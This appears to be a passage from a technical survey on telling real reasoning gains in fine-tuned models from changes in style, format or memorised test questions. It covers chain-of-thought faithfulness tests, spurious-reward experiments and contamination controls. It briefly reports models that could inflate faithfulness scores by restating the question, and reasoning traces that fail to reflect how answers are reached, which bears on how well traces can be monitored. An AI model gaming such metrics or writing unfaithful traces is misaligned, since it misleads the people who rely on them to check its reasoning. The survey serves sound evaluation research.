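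Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks after RLVR, and sufficiency fell in 17. Both rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved, and some traces lost all content. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model of similar size ended up writing only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

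The 50-point mark describes these tasks and is not a general threshold. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

### A control that answers directly

Because causal importance penalises double-checking, Yu and colleagues needed evidence that didn't depend on it. They trained the same starting model again on the same tasks, but with a prompt that made it answer immediately.

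On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was on average 5.3 points more accurate than the one that wrote traces. On tasks where either score stayed high, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. Low scores therefore mostly occurred on tasks that the model could learn without a trace, and RLVR raised accuracy on those tasks without improving the written reasoning.

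The control shows that a trace was unnecessary, but the trained model may still have used it, just as a person may use a calculator for sums they could do in their head. The models were also small and their traces short, so the results may not apply to models that write thousands of tokens on hard problems.

### Repairing the traces

Yu's team next took eight tasks where both scores were close to zero and gave the model a short round of SFT before RLVR. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the example traces, and the training left out the final answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of RLVR.

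| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model's methods, since its traces show how to solve the tasks even without stating the answers.

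The researchers also tried adding one of the scores to the reward:

reward = correctness + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

Rewarding either sufficiency or causal importance generally raised both scores, with little change in accuracy. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, so the team also scored the traces after removing any restatement of the question, and the gain remained. They did no similar check for causal importance, though a model could raise that score by leaving the decisive step until the end.

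Higher scores also don't guarantee that a trace is sound. A model trained with the causal importance reward responded to a puzzle about swapping ones and zeros in a short string by giving two lists of unexplained numbers and concluding that the answer was 557. Anyone who trains on one of these scores should use a different test to judge the result.

### What other kinds of fine-tuning do

SFT can make a model's answer depend less on its trace if the training examples contain no reasoning. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematics questions. Only the mathematics examples included reasoning steps. After training on medical or common-sense questions, the Llama model more often gave the same answer when the researchers cut its trace short or replaced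 part of it with filler. The GPT models' results on these tests changed little.

The cause may be that the fine-tuned Llama model lost the ability to write a helpful trace rather than the ability to use one. In one trace, about diagnosing an eye condition, the model repeated in step after step that the patient had pain and blurry vision, so cutting the trace would remove nothing useful.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent, or explain any change of position, both with and without the planted argument. The planted argument also had to change its conclusion. Twelve open reasoning models failed this test in 49.7% of cases. Comparisons within model families indicated that adding reinforcement learning after SFT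 can make a model less faithful even when its accuracy does not drop.

Part of this result is hard to interpret because the definition counts a model as unfaithful when it spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, since its conclusion didn't change. If reinforcement learning made models better at catching errors, their faithfulness scores would fall. This can't explain the whole result, because Han and colleagues attribute most failures to inconsistency between the parts of a response.

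Xin found almost no effect on the box task. On problems where the model's own earlier steps were right, base and post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters followed the altered state at rates within 3 percentage points of each other. At 1.7 billion parameters, the base model followed it 58% of the time and the post-trained model 86%, but the post-trained model was also much better at tracking the boxes. Xin turned off the models' long reasoning mode and supplied worked examples in a fixed format, so the results don't show how the models use the traces they would normally write.

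These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Training on the box task leaves the model dependent on the trace because the task requires one. Many Reasoning Gym tasks don't, so a model trained on them with RLVR can learn to reach the answer without relying on its trace. A drop in dependence after fine-tuning may even be a sign of progress, if the model has learned to do reliably in one pass what used to take several steps.

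Disclosure of hints can change without a matching change in how much the answer depends on the trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked how well a second model could tell from the traces whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced answers the second model caught, multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly cleared. During RLVR on two small reasoning models, this score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint in that period, which favours lucky measurements. The researchers link the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the trace.

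Training directly for faithfulness has had mixed results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded traces that helped a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. Faithfulness improved for cues that push a model towards an answer but not for cues that push it away from one. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning for faithful traces lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 20%. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded consistent traces in models that process images and text, but training collapsed onto shortcuts.

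### Which tests to run

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace | When the model settled on its answer | Whether later checking would have caught a mistake |
| Inserting an error | Whether the answer follows the written steps | Why an answer stayed the same, unless someone reads the continuation |
| Replacing it with filler | Whether extra tokens alone help | Whether the strange text confused the model |
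| Paraphrasing | Whether exact wording matters | Whether the model needed the content |
| Adding a hint | Whether the trace mentions a known influence | Whether the answer depends on the rest of the trace |
| Sufficiency | Whether a reader can reach the answer from the trace | Whether the model used the trace |
| Training to answer directly | Whether a model can learn the task without traces | Whether the model trained with traces uses them |

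The easiest first test is to have the original and fine-tuned models answer the test questions with and without a trace. If the fine-tuned model does as well without one, its traces can't be the reason for its accuracy on that test. If it does worse, the evaluator should cut both models' traces at about ten points and publish the result at each point, because an average would hide whether the answer settled early in the trace or never depended on it.

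Inserting an error into the trace is the best complement to cutting the trace. The evaluator should place the error early, before the trace states the answer, and sort the resulting answers into those that follow the error, those that openly correct it, and those that return to the original answer without explanation. Only the last group suggests that the model ignored its trace. The evaluator also needs a control with unchanged traces, because sampling alone changes some answers. If 8% of answers change when the model continues from the unchanged trace and 20% change after an error, the error accounts for only about 12 percentage points.

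Exchanging traces helps explain any difference between the models. The evaluator gives each model the other's partial traces and asks for an answer. Suppose the fine-tuned model follows the starting model's traces as closely as the starting model does, but the fine-tuned model's traces have little effect on either model. Then training changed what the model writes, not how it uses a trace. All these comparisons should use questions on which both models wrote a complete trace.

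If people will monitor the traces, a hint test is worth adding, with both easy hints and hints that take the model several steps to decipher. The direct-answer control gives the clearest evidence of whether training needed traces, but it requires a second training run, so it is practical mainly for developers.

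## Telling better reasoning from changed style or remembered answers

Even if a fine-tuned model gets more answers right, writes longer reasoning traces and depends on those traces, it may have learned mainly to format answers or recall test questions. Ruling this out requires controls, which are versions of the training or the test altered to remove one possible cause of a gain while keeping another.

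### Changes that look like better reasoning

| What fine-tuning changes | The false gain | The control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The grading program can read more of the answers | Grade both models leniently, and train a copy on format alone |
| Length | More traces finish, or each answer gets more computation | Raise the token limit, and give the starting model as many tokens |
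| Self-checking phrases | "Wait" and "let me check" make a trace look careful | Plant an error and count how often the model corrects it |
| Tone | Raters and judges prefer long, fluent or confident answers | Count correct answers, and hide which model wrote each one |
| Recall of test questions | The model repeats a solution it has seen | Use altered problems, and problems newer than the training data |

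*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes an early case in which style misled evaluators. The researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples barely covered, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. The models had learned ChatGPT's style without much of its factual accuracy.

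### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Mathematics tests with a program as grader avoid the problem of tone, but a score can still rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several different rules for giving a reward:

- The random rule gave every response a 50% chance of a reward.
- The format rule rewarded any response with something inside the box that marks a final answer.
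- The majority rule rewarded the model's own most common answer out of 64, right or wrong.
- The wrong-answer rule used only questions where that most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that repeated it.

The paper's starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 was too low, so the third column recalculates each gain from the 64.3% that Hochlehnert's team measured. This assumes the trained models' scores stay the same.

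| Reward | MATH-500 gain, as published | MATH-500 gain from 64.3% | AIME 2024 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 | 12.2 | – |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Format only | 13.8 | −1.1 | 10.3 |

*Spurious Rewards*, a summary on the chip company Graphcore's research blog, makes a similar rough adjustment. The higher baseline eliminates the format gain but leaves the gains from random and wrong-answer rewards unexplained.

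The effect of a reward depends heavily on the starting model. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, format and wrong-answer rewards produced clear gains, but random rewards worked less reliably. OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and false rewards left Llama 3 models about the same or worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained little.

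*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a later study, suggests that Qwen models are not the only ones that can improve with random rewards. It used synthetic school mathematics problems to test OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of training. Early checkpoints hardly improved even with correct rewards, while later ones did improve. From mid-training onward, a phase that follows the main pretraining, some runs also reached high accuracy with random rewards. The effect of random rewards therefore seems to depend more on what a checkpoint has already learned than on which company made it.

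### Why random rewards can raise a score

Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because they favour right and wrong responses equally. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. GRPO calculates the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further out but still applies those that would bring it back.

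Wu and colleagues work through two cases of how clipping affects a token's probability. If the old probability was 0.85, training pushes it back up when it falls below 0.68, but would push it back down only above 1.02, which is impossible. If the old probability was 0.5, training pushes it back up below 0.4 and back down above 0.6. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. When Shao's team turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance.

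In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, which the model could not run, so it predicted the output. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That rise of about 10 points is roughly half of the published gain.

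A prompt can have a similar effect. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task gave a 19.4% improvement over the default prompt.

The researchers also withheld the reward from any response containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong-answer rewards still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code therefore can't be the whole explanation. Less repetition in the responses may also have contributed.

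### Remembered test questions

The model might also be recalling the test. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models only the first part of each question. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

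| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

A memorization test that has a model complete a truncated question must not cut the question off too late, because the ending is often predictable. Even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 questions exactly when given the first 80% of each.

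A model that completes a partly shown question may remember the answer, or it may solve the question after completing it. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time. If it had solved only questions it completed word for word, at its usual rate of about 64%, it would have scored about 35%. Remembered solutions may explain some of the difference, but so may completions that reworded the question without changing its meaning.

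Wu's team then tried the different rewards on problems that no model could have seen. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers. Many of the answers have long decimals, so the correct reward measures closeness. For a model's answer a and the right answer b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

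The researchers trained on 700 problems and tested on 300. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 samples from the starting model. False rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding every wrong answer and no right one made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from false rewards to contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with false rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But the fresh problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are also pure arithmetic, so a habit that helps with choosing a method may have little effect on them.

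Shao's team also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed as accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which can't be explained by the model remembering the old answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical model of why false rewards can help even when the tests aren't contaminated.

The two AIME editions make a closer comparison, because they have the same form and only the 2024 one shows signs of contamination. False rewards added about 10 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and all the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, but the pattern fits Wu's account.

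The evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500 questions is strong. Researchers have not settled how much of the gain from false rewards comes from remembered answers and how much from habits such as writing code. Either way, the rewards supplied no information about how to solve the problems. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends using false rewards as a control and testing new methods on several model families.

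### Subtracting the format-only gain

Suppose a model scores 50% before training, 64% after training with a format-only reward, and 72% after training with correct rewards. Up to 14 of the 22 points gained may come from format. The other 8 are only a rough estimate of the gain from better reasoning.

One reason is that the effects of format and reasoning can multiply. Suppose the starting model solves 64% of the problems, but the grading program can read only 78% of its correct answers, which gives the score of 50%. Fixing the format alone raises the score to 64%. Improving the reasoning alone, so that the model solves 72%, raises the score to about 56%. The same improvement in reasoning therefore adds about 6 points before the format is fixed and 8 points afterwards.

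A format-only reward can also change more than format. In Shao's experiment, it stopped raising the score without Python, so its effect came largely from how the model worked on the problem. Subtracting the whole gain would have removed some of that effect along with the effect of style. A format-only reward can also make the effect of format look too small, because a model rewarded for any boxed answer may learn to box a quick guess, which would lower its score. Both trained scores also depend partly on chance, so a second training run could change either of them.

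Before training a control model, an evaluator can retest the starting model under better conditions. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model with worked examples in the prompt. Suppose a model scores 50% before training and 72% after. If worked examples and a more lenient grading program raise the starting model's score to 62%, then 12 of the 22 points gained require no training.

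### Training on wrong or scrambled traces

For supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding control is to train on damaged example traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces generated by Alibaba's QwQ, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces. The averages below cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

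| Training traces | MATH-500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Correct | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6% | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| All self-checking phrases removed | 86.6% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 84.2% | 53.5% |
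| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 77.0% | 44.5% |

The paper gives the starting model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little.

The results suggest that the model learned more than a style. Shuffling kept the vocabulary and the long traces but removed most of the gain. More than 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled traces began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted wrote nine times as many tokens as the starting model and used self-checking phrases 45 times as often, but was no more accurate. Removing those phrases from the training traces lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

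The content of each step in a trace matters more than Li and colleagues suggest. They conclude that structure matters and content has little effect, but training on traces with every digit replaced destroyed the model's ability, and training on steps from other problems made it worse than no training at all. Traces with wrong final answers may also have mostly good content, since, as *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out, they contain many correct steps that a model can reuse. If a 20-step solution contains one arithmetic error, the other 19 steps may still show a sound method.

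Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, extended the test to several Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained models on either the 22,222 right responses or the 25,778 wrong ones. Training on the wrong responses produced 94.7% as much gain in mathematics as training on the right ones. The Qwen3-4B base model had not simply memorised the wrong answers, because training on them raised its accuracy on the same problems from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on the right responses.

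In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained two larger models only on problems that each model could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Both models improved about as much as they did when trained on a random set of problems, so new knowledge about particular problems is unlikely to explain the gains. The researchers argue that the training teaches a model to organise what it already knows into a sustained, step-by-step solution.

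However, answer format may explain some of these gains. Before training, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 14.4% and 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of their responses probably had no readable answer. The result for Llama is more convincing because that model had already learned to follow instructions. Llama's average score over general knowledge, science and code rose from 25.7% to 31.3% after training on wrong responses and to 32.2% after training on right ones.

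Together, the two studies suggest that models learned a useful procedure, though perhaps one they could already carry out some of the time. They don't show that correct training data is unnecessary, because the wrong traces were capable models' attempts to solve the problem.

In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (May 2026) trained two Polish models on four versions of the same reasoning traces, keeping the questions and final answers fixed. The traces were detailed, summarised, lengthened, or rewritten in vague, childlike language that kept the train of thought but hid calculations and details. The childlike version lowered the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model's accuracy on Polish reasoning questions from 62.4% to 49.7%, while the detailed version raised it to 67.1% and the lengthened one to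 70.1%. Keeping the structure of the reasoning was therefore not enough to improve accuracy. For the smaller PLLuM model, the detailed traces were best and the lengthened ones lowered accuracy slightly.

Langner and colleagues also ranked the four versions by properties such as repetitiveness and logical validity, and compared these rankings with the models' gains. For Bielik, repetitiveness had a perfect rank correlation with gains on a hard English reasoning test. With only four versions, each correlation has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect by luck. The paper's main comparison contains 108 correlations, so four or five should be perfect by chance, and six were. These properties are worth testing further, but the evidence is too weak to choose training data by them yet.

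### Altered and fresh problems

Changing the test can show whether a gain depends on particular questions. GSM-Symbolic (2024) popularised one method, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. The evaluator tests the model on the original and altered problems before and after fine-tuning, then compares the gains on the two sets.

Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on the original problems and from 45% to 64% on the altered ones. The gain on the altered problems is then 19 points, almost as large as the 20-point gain on the originals. If accuracy on the altered problems rises only from 45% to 49%, most of the gain is specific to the original questions. The 5-point gap before training also matters, because it may come from harder arithmetic in the altered problems or from original questions the model remembers from pretraining.

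Each kind of change tests something different:

- New names should make no difference to a model that understands the problem.
- New numbers prevent the model from repeating an old answer but still let it repeat a memorised method.
- A new condition can require a different method. If a bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, the chance of drawing two reds is 3/10 without replacement and 9/25 with it. A model that still answers 3/10 after the condition changes may be reciting the familiar version, so the evaluator should count such answers separately.

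Rewording problems can also show how narrow a model's habit is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B handled familiar problems with new numbers, but it stopped writing code when Shao's team gave the problems a different story.

Problems newer than all the training data, including the starting model's pretraining data, guard against recall of both the answer and the method's exact wording. In the earlier comparison of AIME editions, LIMR's gain from reinforcement learning disappeared on the 2025 questions, while OpenThinker's gain from supervised fine-tuning remained. Yu and colleagues report that right and wrong training traces also gave similar results on AIME 2026 and a newer set of programming problems. Correct rewards produced gains on Wu's newly generated arithmetic, so reinforcement learning can produce gains without remembered questions.

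However, a new edition may closely resemble older ones. A gain on it shows that the model isn't repeating answers, but not that the skill extends to unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### Equal length and unlike tasks

Fine-tuning on long traces also makes a model use more computation per answer. After training on QwQ's correct traces, Li's model wrote an average of 3,972 tokens per MATH-500 answer, compared with 684 before. On AIME 2024 the average rose from 825 to 15,902.

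An evaluator can also give the starting model the same total number of tokens as the fine-tuned model, instead of cutting the fine-tuned model's traces short. On MATH-500, that would allow the starting model five or six attempts at each problem, and its most common answer would count as its final one. If this matches the fine-tuned model's accuracy, the fine-tuned model uses the extra computation differently but no more effectively than voting does.

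Li and colleagues made a related comparison on OlympiadBench. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces did about as well as their starting models did when scored on the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the model trained on QwQ's traces used nearly seven times as many tokens on this test as it did before fine-tuning. But a program that knew the right answers picked the starting models' best attempts, which a user couldn't do, so the fine-tuned model offers something that extra attempts alone don't.

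Transfer to different kinds of tasks is the hardest test, and the results are mixed. In Yu's experiments, training on mathematics traces also improved average scores on general knowledge, science and programming. Li's model was trained on 17,000 of R1's mathematics and programming traces. Its English mathematics scores rose, but its score on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, fell from 42.3% to 33.7%. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model that gets 84.8% on MATH-500, so poor answer extraction may have affected the comparison.

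Langner's study found a similar split in the smaller Polish model. Detailed Polish traces raised its accuracy on Polish reasoning questions from 31.6% to 37.4%, but its score on the hard English test fell from 17.2% to 9.4%. Evidence that reasoning has improved in general should therefore include a test in another subject and, for a multilingual model, another language.

### When a gain counts as better reasoning

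No single control justifies the claim that a model reasons better. The following results together would:

- The gain remains when both models have suitable prompts, a lenient grading program and enough tokens.
- Correct rewards clearly beat random and format-only rewards on the same starting model, or intact traces clearly beat shuffled ones.
- Most of the gain survives on altered and fresh problems, including some that need a different method.
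- The starting model can't match the gain with the same number of tokens.
- Blind graders find more valid traces on the same questions, and the model does worse when it has to answer directly.
- At least one unlike task also improves.

If only the first three hold, the evaluator can say that the model has improved at mathematics problems of that kind. Even if all of them hold, they would not show that the model gained a new ability, which evaluators can test for with pass@k. A claim that the model's confidence has improved needs its own control, such as an outside predictor.

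Researchers still disagree about how to separate style from reasoning. Chandak and colleagues don't count a gain as a new reasoning ability if a better prompt could produce it. By that standard, much of the effect of teaching Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write Python is a change in style. But writing a program can also be a way of working through a problem, and whether it helps depends on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it, and about 94% of its average gain came from questions where training made it stop writing code.

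Checking work raises the same difficulty, because it's both a writing habit and a way to find mistakes, but its effect on answers can be measured. Suppose a model's first answers are right on 60 of 100 questions. If its checks correct 10 wrong answers and change 2 right answers to wrong ones, it ends with 68 right. If they correct one and make another wrong, the trace may look careful but the model still has 60 right.
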